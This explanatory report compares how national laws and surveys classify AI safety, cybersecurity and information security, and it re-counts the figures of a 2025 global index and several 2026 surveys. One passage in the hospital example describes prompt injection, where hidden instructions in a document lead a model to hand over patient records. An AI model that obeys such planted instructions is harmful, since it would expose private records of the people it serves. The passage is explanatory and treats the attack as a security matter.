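# How national laws treat AI safety, cybersecurity and information security

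## What AI safety, cybersecurity and information security protect

AI safety, cybersecurity and information security all deal with harm involving computers. AI safety aims to protect people from harm by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Cybersecurity aims to protect computers, networks and services, including AI systems, from damage by people. Information security aims to keep information confidential, accurate and available. National laws draw on all three fields, sometimes within one statute. Legislatures wrote computer security laws decades before anyone drafted a law on AI.

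This history makes it hard to tell what a country's "AI safety law" does. A statute that punishes people for breaking into computers protects AI systems along with all other computers, but it doesn't limit what an AI system may do when nobody has broken in. To find out what a country's law covers, a reader has to ask which risk it addresses, whom it binds, and whether any agreed method of testing AI supports it. The answers depend on a few terms that engineers, lawyers and translators use differently.

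### Definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards and guidance, offers a convenient reference point. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI risk framework, "safe" and "secure" are separate properties. The definition of "safe" comes from a specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC: a safe system does not, "under defined conditions", bring about a state that endangers "human life, health, property, or the environment". A secure system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability through protections against unauthorised access and use. (NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.)

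The ISO/IEC definition covers any dangerous state, whether a bad design, a careless user or an intruder caused it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws a sharper line based on intent, assigning unintended harm to safety and deliberate attack to security. It uses the example of a message on a noisy line to show that the two threats need different tools. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal accidental corruption. But a forger can compute a new checksum for the altered text, so protection against forgery requires a secret key.

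Separating AI safety from security by intent is difficult in cases of misuse. Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks an AI model how to poison a relative, and the model explains. The user meant harm but did not break into anything. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Lin and colleagues quote as an example of overly broad usage, counts stopping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. The narrower definition may well be better for engineers choosing tools, but the broader one works better for reading laws, because a rule about such a request regulates what the model does for its users, and a law against intrusion may not apply at all. On the broader definition, AI safety means preventing serious harm from an AI system's own behaviour, failure or misuse, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

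Cybersecurity and information security are much closer to each other. The glossary entry for NIST's *INFOSEC*, which takes its wording from US statute, covers protecting information and information systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The aim is to preserve three properties, which NIST also defines one by one:

- confidentiality: unauthorised people and programs cannot get at the information;
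- integrity: the information stays accurate and complete;
- availability: authorised people can reach and use it on demand.

One definition of cybersecurity, under NIST's *computer security* entry, covers preventing damage to computers and communications systems, protecting them and restoring them, along with the information they contain. For anything electronic, cybersecurity and information security are nearly the same. But information security also covers paper records, so it includes failures such as leaving a folder of printed patient charts on a bus.

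Some governments also use "information security" to mean controlling what people publish through legal duties to remove, block or label material. "Content control" is a clearer name for this separate activity.

### Four failures at one hospital

A hypothetical example shows where the boundaries between AI safety, cybersecurity and information security fall. A hospital licenses a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks) from a software company. Staff connect the model to patient records, doctors ask it about doses, and it publishes health advice directly on the hospital's public website. Four things then go wrong on separate occasions.

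| What happens | AI safety | Cybersecurity | Information security | Content control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder steals patient records | No | Yes | Yes (confidentiality) | No |
| An intruder alters the model | Yes, if the change could seriously harm patients | Yes | Yes (integrity) | No |
| The untouched model recommends a fatal dose | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model publishes false health advice | Yes, if following it could cause serious harm | No | Only where the term extends to published content | Yes, where the law restricts such material |

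The theft is the clearest case, provided the intruder bypassed the model. An intruder might instead get the model to hand over the files by hiding instructions in a document it reads, which engineers call prompt injection. Lin and colleagues class this as a security attack, but they add that a model with poor judgement about whom to trust is more vulnerable to it. A safety rule about how models respond to hostile instructions could therefore matter as much as a rule about passwords.

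When an intruder alters a hospital's dosing model, all three fields apply, but they lead to different duties. A computer crime statute lets prosecutors pursue the intruder. A cybersecurity rule might make the hospital report the break-in and repair its defences. A safety duty would require someone to check that the system's doses are right before doctors start using it again, which neither of the other laws necessarily requires.

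The fatal dose is a test case for any law called an AI safety law. Nobody broke in, no record leaked, and a security audit would find every file as it should be. The inaccurate dose is not a failure of integrity either, because integrity in NIST's glossary is about protecting the accuracy and completeness of assets, which here would be the stored records and the model itself. Both are intact, and the model produced the wrong answer as new output. So the hospital could meet every security requirement and still give a patient a fatal dose.

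A model can do exactly what its designers specified and still be unsafe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises AI developers for "equating safety measures with a system meeting its intent". For example, if the specification for a dosing model omits kidney function, the model can meet it in full and recommend a dose that would kill a patient with failing kidneys.

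Preventing false health advice on the website overlaps only partly with content control. A content rule applies because of what the page contains, so it would usually apply even if a nurse had written the page. It can also cover material that poses no danger to health. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a Chinese standard, issued in the name of AI safety, whose list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Some of the other risks match international safety standards, so the document does not belong wholly under either content control or AI safety.

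### One word for safety and security

The Chinese standard also raises a problem of language, because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) lists concepts that Chinese engineers have named using this word, including AI safety, AI security, functional safety, cybersecurity and information security. The paper argues that this makes requirements documents, paper titles and indexes of standards ambiguous, and proposes a separate word, 安保性 (*anbaoxing*), for security. For example, the British government's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, is now called the AI Security Institute. English readers saw a change of emphasis in the new name, but this is lost in a Chinese translation that uses *anquan* for both words.

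The German word *Sicherheit* has the same feature. The linguistics chapter *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024) compares the English, German and Chinese words and concludes that their meanings differ more than many people would expect, so even *Sicherheit* and *anquan* are not simply equivalent. In Chinese official usage, for instance, state security includes cultural security and social stability, according to Hellström's dictionary entry *Security*.

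Translating 安全 as only "safety" or only "security" can mislead English readers. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper is titled "AI Security", yet its account of people's worries about AI starts with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, fictional rules meant to stop robots from harming humans. Most English speakers would call that safety. Translators can also use both words. China Media Project notes that Chinese technology companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全 in December 2024, and that the English version uses "AI safety and security".

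The term "AI security" is ambiguous even in English. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that it may refer to protecting AI systems from cyber threats or to what advanced AI means for national security. A law on either subject could reasonably be called an AI security law.

If two people count laws by searching English translations, one for "safety" and the other for "security", they may classify the same Chinese or German statute differently, or one of them may miss it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang 2026) gives figures that show how large the effect could be. The study measured which words occur near each other in official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China, treating *anquan*, the Chinese word for both ideas, as a single item and keeping the two English words separate. In the American texts, "safety" appears in 280 short passages and "security"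 in 285, with both words in 67 of them. Counting passages that contain either word therefore gives 498, almost 80 per cent more than a search for "safety" alone.

Guo and Zhang find that *anquan* is most strongly associated with "stability", while "safety" in EU texts is associated with "health". They infer that in Chinese policy *anquan* is in practice synonymous with keeping social order. The association with "stability" is fairly weak, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 means that two words occur only together (the European pairing scores 0.52). Part of the contrast may also come from comparing *anquan*, which covers both "safety" and "security", with "safety" alone. The broader finding that governments can mean different things by the same term does not depend on this inference.

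Checking a translation by translating it back can miss a confusion between "safety" and "security". For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) had no sufficiently fluent readers for texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean. They used AI-assisted translation with this round-trip check, and experts resolved any divergences. The procedure is sensible, and they acknowledge that some risk of error remains. But if German *Sicherheit* is translated as "security" where "safety" was the right word, it still comes back as *Sicherheit*, so the check finds no divergence. It helps more to ignore the law's title and look at the event that triggers a duty. If the duty would apply to the hospital's untouched model after the fatal dose, the law covers AI safety, whatever its name in English.

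### Binding law, guidance and technical frameworks

Texts on the same subject can differ in whether anyone has to obey them. Binding law is a statute, regulation or order in force whose breach has a legal consequence, such as a fine. Guidance is official advice, a set of principles or a voluntary code that people can ignore without penalty. A technical framework is a published method, standard or tool for assessing or testing AI systems. NIST's AI framework, for example, sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

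In the hospital example, a health ministry circular recommending that a pharmacist check every dose the model suggests would be guidance. A regulation that fines hospitals for skipping the check would be binding law. A protocol for measuring how often the model gets doses wrong would be a technical framework, which the hospital could use or ignore unless a law required it.

A draft bill can use the word "must" throughout and still bind nobody, which is why Schwab and colleagues separate proposals from hard law (binding), soft law (mostly guidance and codes) and national strategies. Some texts are still hard to classify. In their discussion, they count a 2025 resolution on AI in Brazil's courts, from the National Council of Justice, among the few hard-law texts that define general-purpose AI, but in their list of sources they label it soft law. The Council can give orders to courts but not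 to the public, so readers can disagree about whether its resolutions are hard law.

### Developers and deployers

A binding duty also needs someone to carry it out. The developer trains an AI model, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. In the example, the software company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer.

The legal distinction between AI models and AI systems follows a technical one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international scientific meeting, defines an AI model as a program that turns inputs into outputs, and an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. According to Schwab and colleagues, legal obligations on a model fall on its developer, while obligations on a system can extend to the deployer. If a law refers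 only to "AI", it is unclear whether the developer or the deployer has to act.

The fatal dose could result from a fault in the model or in the hospital's software. Suppose the model confuses adult and child doses because of how the company trained it. The hospital can add a pharmacist's check, but it probably cannot repair the model. A duty to test models before release addresses this kind of mistake. Now suppose the model is sound, but the hospital's software sends it a child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. A 20-kilogram child would be recorded as weighing 44 kilograms, and the dose would more than double. The company could not find this error by testing its model, because the error is in the hospital's software. A duty to test systems where people use them addresses this second kind of mistake.

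Security duties divide in a similar way. The hospital holds the patient records, so the duty to protect them naturally falls to the hospital. If the model runs on the company's servers, only the company can stop an intruder from altering it. Other firms may also have duties. For AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* spreads responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects.

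The hospital's national regulators can reach the hospital, but the developer may be on another continent. Most countries are in this position with the most capable models, which Schwab and colleagues describe as the work of companies that these states "cannot license or tax". A government can write and enforce a strict duty for hospitals but have no power to find out how the company trained the model or what its tests showed.

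## Sorting laws by the risk they address, with a 2025 survey re-counted

The common claim that most national AI safety laws are really about cybersecurity comes from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which a team under Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in February. The index scores 40 countries on how ready they are to deal with AI safety. It reports that 17 of them have legal or technical instruments related to AI safety, and that nine have both a law and a technical or policy framework. It also reports that most of the laws focus on cybersecurity and information security, and that laws specifically about AI safety are "relatively scarce".

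The claim may reflect what governments have done, or only what the compilers chose to include in their table. An appendix to the index lists every law they counted, so a reader can check by applying the same questions to each entry.

### Six questions to ask of any law

1. Is the instrument in force, and is it binding?
2. What harm does it aim to prevent?
3. Does that harm need an attacker, or can an AI system cause it alone?
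4. Whom does it bind?
5. Does the duty apply before release, or only after harm?
6. Does the text name or define AI?

Schwab and colleagues used a similar method to map rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions. They coded individual provisions as well as whole laws, because existing inventories often list a country's instruments but not the duties these impose, or on whom.

Whether a law is in force depends on the date. A bill can fail in parliament, an act can take effect years after it passes, and a temporary law can expire. A statute in force may also impose no duties on the companies it concerns, for instance if it only encourages them to share information. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are in binding law.

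The event that triggers a duty is better evidence of a law's aim than the law's title. It also usually shows whether the duty depends on an attacker, meaning someone who breaks into a system or tampers with it, not a customer who misuses a chatbot. Some duties apply with or without an attacker. For example, if a hospital must report every long failure of its computers, it must do so whether an intruder or its own AI system caused the failure.

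It matters whom a law binds because a law can apply to everyone without requiring AI developers to take any action. A ban on hacking, for example, only requires a developer not to hack anyone, so the developer can still release an untested model.

Schwab and colleagues distinguish three targets of a prohibition, each of which implies enforcement at a different stage. A ban on what a system can do, such as helping someone design a nerve agent, implies testing in advance. A ban on a particular use, such as cloning a voice for fraud, implies policing what people do with the system. A ban on a harmful outcome implies incident reports and liability afterwards. In their sample, prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement mostly comes after harm has occurred.

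Whether the text mentions AI comes last because it is the weakest evidence. A law on medical devices could require a manufacturer to prove that a dosing model is safe without using the term. Three-quarters of the binding instruments in Schwab and colleagues' sample do not define general-purpose AI. The researchers accepted a law written in neutral language if it targeted a harm specific to such AI and explicitly extended its duties to material that AI had generated or altered.

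For the US, the appendix to the *Global Index for AI Safety* gives only a number, S.754, which is the Senate bill number for the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress enacted the law in December 2015 with a ten-year limit (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026.

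So the law is in force, but only just. It protects companies from some legal risks when they share data about cyber threats with the government and each other. The harm it addresses is a cyberattack, which requires an attacker. Sharing is voluntary, both before a product's release and after an attack. The House of Representatives has passed a renewal to 2035 that would add a definition of AI to the statute. If the Senate agrees, a keyword search for laws that define AI will find this one, although its subject will still be cyberattacks.

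### What the compilers entered

The appendix has one column for laws and another for frameworks. The table below keeps its entries, with some titles shortened, and adds a column that classifies the laws based on their titles.

| Country | Law entered | Subject, by title | Framework entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Online Safety Act 2021 | Online content | Engaging with Artificial Intelligence |
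| Canada | Bill C-26 | Cybersecurity | None |
| China | Cybersecurity Law | Cybersecurity | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| France | None | | Self-assessment guide for AI systems |
| Germany | Second IT security law | Cybersecurity | AI Assessment Catalog |
| Japan | Cyber Security Basic Bill | Cybersecurity | Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety |
| Malaysia | Cyber Security Act 2024 | Cybersecurity | None |
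| Netherlands | None | | AI Impact Assessment |
| New Zealand | None | | Algorithm Impact Assessment User Guide |
| Russia | Amendments to the information law | Online content or information | None |
| Saudi Arabia | Anti-Cyber Crime Law | Cybercrime | Security and compliance assessments for AI models |
| Singapore | Cybersecurity (Amendment) Bill | Cybersecurity | AI Verify |
| South Africa | Cybercrimes and Cybersecurity Bill | Cybercrime | None |
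| South Korea | National Cyber Security Bill | Cybersecurity | AI Development Guide |
| Thailand | Cybersecurity Act | Cybersecurity | None |
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Online content | Inspect |
| United States | S.754 | Cybersecurity | AI Risk Management Framework |

The totals are correct. There are 14 law entries and 12 framework entries, nine countries have both, and 17 have at least one. Nine of the laws concern cybersecurity, two cybercrime, and three online content or information, and none is an AI statute. The title of South Africa's law mentions both cybercrime and cybersecurity, so it could also be counted as a cybersecurity law, which would make the split ten, one and three.

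But the main text's list of nine countries includes New Zealand and omits Singapore, while the table shows no law for New Zealand and an entry in each column for Singapore. The table is probably right, since it gives a link for each Singaporean entry. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* repeats the list with New Zealand in it. The article also credits Saudi Arabia with 8.3 per cent of the world's AI safety research, but in the index that figure is the share of Saudi Arabia's own AI papers that deal with safety. The country's 217 safety papers are less than 1 per cent of the total for the 40 countries.

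Eleven of the 14 titles concern attacks on computers or their defence, and nothing in them suggests a duty to check what an AI system does when nobody has interfered with it. The other three laws, on content or information, are different because a chatbot could publish harmful material without being attacked. Still, no title in the column suggests that anyone would have had to check the hospital's model before it recommended a fatal dose.

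Sorting laws by title is only a first pass, because a cybersecurity law can contain a clause on AI. Legislatures also amend old laws. China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, eight months after the index came out.

### What became of the six bills

Six of the 14 law entries cite bills: those for Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The American, Japanese, Singaporean and South African bills had led to enacted laws by February 2025. Japan's bill became the Basic Act on Cybersecurity in 2014, and Singapore's Parliament passed its amendments in May 2024. South Africa's Parliament dropped the cybersecurity half of its bill, and the rest became the Cybercrimes Act, which the president signed in 2021. The link in the appendix therefore leads to cybersecurity duties that never became law.

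The South Korean link leads to a bill that the government proposed in 2017 and that lapsed when that National Assembly's term ended in 2020. South Korea had security statutes in force, such as a 2001 act on protecting information infrastructure, so the compilers could have listed one of those instead.

Canada's Bill C-26 came much closer to becoming law. In December 2024 the House of Commons was considering the Senate's amendments to it, according to openparliament.ca's *An Act respecting cyber security*. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, as Gowling WLG's *Privacy and cyber bills* explains. The index listed it under national laws and regulations a month later.

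A successor, Bill C-8, became law in June 2026. The Government of Canada (2026) describes two main parts. One changes the Telecommunications Act and took effect at once. The other, the Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act, comes into force in stages and requires designated operators in finance, telecommunications, energy and transport to protect their critical computer systems. Violations could bring fines of C$15 million, according to the law firm BLG (2025), which updated its article after the bill passed.

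The six questions can also be applied to the Government of Canada's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2026). The Act is binding, but some provisions are not yet in force, and these are shaded in the official online text. The risk it addresses is fairly clear, namely damage to the computer systems behind essential services. The duties fall on the operators of those services, so an AI developer has none unless it is also a designated operator. They apply while a system is running and after an incident, and don't depend on the release of an AI model. The hospital is outside the four sectors.

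Of the 14 entries, 12 correspond to laws that legislatures had enacted by February 2025, and the other two are failed bills. Without those bills, South Korea no longer counts among the countries with both a law and a framework, which leaves eight. Canada drops off the list because the bill was its only entry, which leaves 16 countries with any instrument.

### Laws missing from the column

The omissions matter more than the dead bills. The appendix does not list the EU's AI Act for any of the 13 member states among the 40 countries, although the Act applies directly in all of them. The French and Dutch law cells are empty, and Germany's contains only a law on IT security. The Act had been in force since 1 August 2024, and its first prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, five days before the index appeared.

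The February 2025 survey omits South Korea's Basic Act on AI, which the National Assembly had passed on 26 December 2024. The act took effect only in January 2026, so a survey limited to laws in force could have left it out, but this one includes a bill from 2017 and had no such reason to exclude it. The survey also omits China's measures on generative AI, which regulate public services that produce text, images and other content and had been in force since August 2023.

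If an unfinished bill could count, Canada's Bill C-27 was a more obvious candidate for a list of AI safety laws than C-26, because it contained a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) reports that both bills died on the same day. The survey correctly omitted the main US executive order on AI safety, which President Trump had revoked on 20 January 2025.

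The column omits far too many laws to be a list of general computer laws that also protect AI systems, though that reading would be easier to defend. For example, France has had a law against computer intrusion since 1988, and New Zealand has had an act on harmful digital communications since 2015, which resembles the Australian and British entries at least in subject. Applied consistently, this standard would probably have filled the law cell for nearly all 40 countries. The index also measures cybersecurity separately, using a United Nations agency's ranking that considers countries' cybersecurity laws, so these laws may count twice in a country's score.

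The index lists its method for both columns as "Public Information Survey" and gives no rule for what qualifies. An empty cell could mean that the compilers searched and found nothing, or that they didn't look very far. Schwab and colleagues handle this better by recording a rule as absent only after a researcher had searched a fixed set of official sources and an outside expert had seen the results. They marked the coverage as uncertain if they could not complete the search.

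The Chinese word *anquan* may explain part of the choice, though this is a guess. The appendix translates it as "Safety" in the name of China's AI Safety Governance Framework and as "security" in the name of the Cybersecurity Law. Someone thinking in Chinese could see a law on network *anquan* as belonging in a column on AI *anquan*.

### What the framework column mixes together

The 12 framework entries serve quite different purposes. Singapore's AI Verify and Britain's Inspect are software for testing AI systems. A guide from Japan's safety institute sets out what evaluators should examine. The Dutch and New Zealand documents are impact assessments, in which an organisation works through questions about a system it plans to use. The guide from France's data protection regulator is also for self-assessment.

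Their standing also varies. The German catalogue is published by a research institute, Fraunhofer IAIS, and the Saudi link leads to the website of a private company that offers to assess AI models. Australia's entry is its cybersecurity agency's advice on using AI, which is closer to guidance than to a technical framework.

Each of these fills a cell in the same way, and a country with a filled cell in both columns counts as one of the nine. The appendix does not record whether the law requires anyone to use the framework. Australia's pair combines an act about harmful online content with advice about using AI securely. The count therefore shows only that nine countries have two documents of roughly the right kind, which is much weaker than showing that they have a law backed by an agreed test.

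### How much of the finding depends on the entries

The same team soon adopted a different rule. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), published in July, is a broader survey of AI governance in 40 countries that uses legal data from March 2025. Its count of general AI laws excludes cyber and information technology laws except in special circumstances. It found that 26 of the 40 countries had enacted or were drafting a comprehensive AI law, and that 11 had national rules for a particular field such as self-driving cars or generative AI. It counts the AI Act for EU countries and mentions South Korea's Basic Act and China's work on generative AI. Very little had happened in legislatures between February and March, so the main change was in which laws the team counted.

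Other researchers also leave general laws out. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents at a Washington research centre, covers only documents that directly and substantively address AI, and typically excludes general laws that merely have implications for it. This rule has a drawback too, because a survey that used it would miss a general statute that happened to cover the hospital's faulty model. Researchers can reasonably choose either rule as long as they state their choice and apply it to every country.

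The table below shows the effect on the February 2025 figures. It keeps the compilers' framework column and changes only what counts as a law.

| What counts as a law | Countries with a law | With a law and a framework | With either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entries as printed | 14 | 9 | 17 |
| The same, without the two dead bills | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| The same again, plus the EU AI Act | 24 | 10 | 26 |
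| Only the EU AI Act and China's generative AI measures | 14 | 4 | 22 |

The last row is a minimum because it leaves out narrower AI rules, such as those on self-driving cars. South Korea's Basic Act, now in force, would raise that row's first two figures to 15 and 5. The printed version and the last row both show 14 countries with a law, but only China and Germany are in both groups.

Whether "most" of the laws concern cybersecurity also depends on whether one counts laws or countries. The 12 enacted laws, the EU AI Act and the Chinese measures make 14 instruments. A clear majority of these, nine, still concern cybersecurity or cybercrime, while three concern content or information and two concern AI. Of the 24 countries with at least one of these laws, however, 14 have one written for AI, because the EU AI Act applies in 13 of them. Both counts are correct, but neither is a good guide to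 the world's laws, because the compilers left out so many computer laws.

The claim that laws specifically about AI safety were scarce holds up much better. In February 2025 a binding, AI-specific regime was in force in the EU and China, South Korea's was on its way, and most other governments in the survey had drafts or narrower rules. Later evidence points the same way for the most capable models. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample that had imposed a binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its model by the end of July 2026. (Their sample excludes the United States and China.)

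They also give some support to the idea behind the index's remark about cybersecurity. Four in five of the public bodies they mapped hold mandates older than general-purpose AI, and incidents often must be reported through channels that governments built for other purposes. Governments do seem to rely heavily on older law when they deal with AI. But the index's column doesn't show how much of that older law is about cybersecurity, because its compilers picked at most one law per country and left most countries blank.

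## What later surveys of national AI rules counted, and why they disagree

Four surveys from 2026 are more careful than the February 2025 index about what they count, but their results still seem to conflict. One finds that about half of all countries have a framework on AI safety and security. Another finds that only a quarter have stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. The third survey finds that most provisions on general-purpose AI are not binding law, and the fourth finds that safety is among the most regulated concerns in AI laws.

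All four results can be true at once, because the teams looked at different countries and counted different things. Each team also used its own taxonomy and vocabulary, and *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) argued that AI regulation needs common ones so that people can compare countries.

### Who made the surveys

The broadest survey is the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), produced by the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa with mainly Canadian and British public funding. Researchers looked for government frameworks on 17 topics in 135 countries and assessed 376 of them. A framework could be anything from a statute to a strategy or guideline. The index draws on human rights and on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so "Safety and Security" is one topic among others such as gender equality and labour protections.

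The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how well prepared 24 countries are for risks from non-military uses of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the systems built on them. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and contributors to the report include Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. The two project leaders are Yi Zeng, who also led the February 2025 index, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

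Schwab and colleagues, from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and the policy group The Future Society, chose 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most capable models. This criterion excluded the United States and China. They found 101 relevant instruments, leaving aside defence and national security.

In November 2026, Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, compared 84 AI laws from 19 jurisdictions. Safety was among the most regulated concerns, according to a summary of the results.

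| Survey | Sample | What it counts | Evidence up to | Result on safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | 135 countries | Whether a country has a framework on each of 17 topics | 30 September 2025 | 51% of countries have one on safety and security |
| World Internet Conference | 24 countries | A grade for each country on each of 22 indicators | 31 August 2026 | 34% of grades for technical safety are in the top two levels |
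| Schwab and colleagues | 20 jurisdictions | Provisions on general-purpose AI | 30 July 2026 | Risk assessment provisions name cyber risks about twice as often as loss of control |
| Digital Policy Alert | 19 jurisdictions | 84 AI laws | Published November 2026 | Safety is among the most regulated concerns |

### What counts as safety

Adams and colleagues treat safety and security as a single topic, so a rule against tampering with a model and a rule against dangerous answers are counted under the same heading. Sixty-nine countries have a framework on this topic. About 30 of them had none in the first edition of the survey, published in 2024, which makes this one of the fastest-growing areas. Ten of the countries added since then are in Europe, and nine of those gained their framework through the EU AI Act, so one law accounts for almost a third of the growth.

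The team concludes that governments treat AI safety mainly as a technical problem. The frameworks focus on robustness, reliability, security, resilience and protection against failure or misuse, and do less about harms such as surveillance, intimidation and discrimination. Only 49 countries have a framework on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence, and only 29 of these show evidence of implementing it. The team also found credible evidence in 35 countries that the government itself used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks. More than half of this use involved mass biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places.

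The criticism seems fair for surveillance, but a technical rule can protect people too. A reliability requirement is probably the kind of rule most likely to stop the hospital's model from recommending a fatal dose. Some of the rules the team wants more of also control content. For example, the team recommends Bangladesh's Cyber Security Ordinance of 2025 as an example of how to protect people from AI. The relevant part of that law makes it a crime to create or broadcast harmful content with digital tools, and explicitly mentions AI.

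The World Internet Conference counts a rule only if it specifically addresses AI or explicitly mentions AI systems, which excludes general cybersecurity and data protection rules. It counts EU regulations for France, Germany and Italy. The February 2025 index did the opposite on both points. Anyone who compares Zeng's two reports without noticing this could mistake the change in method for a surge in new laws.

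Schwab and colleagues come closest to separating one risk from another. For each provision on risk assessment, they recorded the risk or risks that the text itself names, rather than inferring them from the industry concerned.

| Risk named in the provision | Number of provisions |
|---|---|
| Cross-cutting risks | 29 |
| Cyber risks | 21 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Threats to democracy or manipulation of society | 15 |
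| Loss of control over an AI system | 11 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 11 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |

These provisions are about assessing the risks of AI, so the 21 that name cyber risks are not cybersecurity laws. They do suggest that governments outside the United States and China think of cyberattacks more readily than of losing control of an AI system. If anything, the team's selection rules would have narrowed this gap, because only texts that addressed loss of control or mass-casualty weapons qualified automatically. The researchers made this rule because they regard these risks as inherent to advanced general-purpose models. But the team also excluded national security instruments, where a government might well deal with weapons.

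The EU also contributes a large share of the provisions on the most catastrophic risks. Five of the 11 on weapons and five of the 11 on loss of control are EU provisions that apply before a model's release. Without the EU, the sample would contain at most six provisions on each subject.

### How the unit changes the result

Adams and colleagues report that 22 per cent of cases in the Global South (developing economies) involve binding instruments, compared with 58 per cent in the Global North (developed economies). A case is one country paired with one topic that its frameworks cover. Peru, for example, has a decree with binding rules on 13 of the 17 topics, so that decree counts as 13 cases.

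Counting cases gives more weight to broad laws, and most of all to EU law. The team accepted the AI Act and two other EU regulations, on data protection and online services, as binding frameworks on ten topics. The survey covers 21 EU countries, so these three laws can produce 210 binding cases. Its regional figures imply 384 binding cases worldwide, so more than half could come from the three laws. The figure of 58 per cent is therefore a much better measure of the reach of EU law than of how many governments in the Global North have written binding rules of their own.

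The binding share is lower when frameworks are counted instead of cases. About 24 per cent of the recent AI frameworks in the survey are binding, compared with 40 per cent of cases worldwide (384 of 963). Part of this difference arises because the framework count includes only recent frameworks, but much of it probably arises because the case count repeats EU regulations for each country and topic.

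Schwab and colleagues found that 22 per cent of provisions were in binding law. This matches the Global South's figure only by coincidence, so neither figure confirms the other. Each of their records usually covers one section of a text, and their sample includes Japan, Germany and the EU as well as Kenya and Peru. They record the EU's texts once rather than repeating them for France and Germany.

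Counting provisions also has a weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. A long text with many sections produces many records, even if its duties are weak. Counting jurisdictions avoids this problem. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have at least one provision on assessing the wider risks of general-purpose AI, but only South Korea, Brazil, Australia and the EU have put any such provision into binding law.

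The percentages in the World Internet Conference's report are shares of grades. Researchers gave each country one of five grades on each indicator, and the report describes the top two as "relatively stable arrangements". Those two make up 51 per cent of the grades for institutions and organisation, 34 per cent for technical safety and evaluation, and 27 per cent for accountability, the weakest of the six areas.

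These averages combine different results. Within technical safety, 11 of the 24 countries reach the top two grades for safety research, but only five do so for controls on deployment, such as the power to suspend a system. In verification and compliance, 16 countries qualify for setting standards, but only six for reporting incidents and sharing near misses (events that almost caused harm). Governments seem to find it easier to publish standards than to get companies to report what went wrong.

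"Relatively stable" is also a generous description of some countries' laws. A country can earn the second-highest grade for laws, policies and ethical rules with one AI law or unpassed bill and one investigation of an AI product. A data protection authority's inquiry into a chatbot could count as the investigation. So the 51 per cent for institutions does not mean that half the countries have AI laws in force. Unlike the February 2025 index, the report publishes its rule for counting bills.

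High-income countries do best overall in the conference's survey. Upper-middle-income countries and the combined lower-middle- and low-income group have similar results, both well below the high-income group. The poorest group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so one country's grades can change its result a lot. The gap between richer and poorer countries is on firmer ground, because Adams and colleagues find one in a much larger sample. Their average scores for responsible AI governance are 55 out of 100 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South. (These scores also reflect broader conditions, such as the rule of law, that tend to be better in rich countries.)

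Some differences come from the surveys' cutoff dates. Adams and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in September 2025, a month before China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. China's measures on human-like AI services followed in April 2026, before the World Internet Conference's cutoff. The two surveys could therefore differ on China even if both teams had counted the same way.

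### How safety law can be both scarce and dominant

Surveys of the same country's laws can all be accurate and still disagree because they count different things. Suppose a country has nine laws on computer security and one AI act, which contains eight duties on safety, seven on transparency and five on record-keeping. A count of all ten laws would show that only one deals with AI safety, while a count of the duties in AI laws would show that safety is the largest category. If the act were still a bill, a count of binding laws would show none on AI safety.

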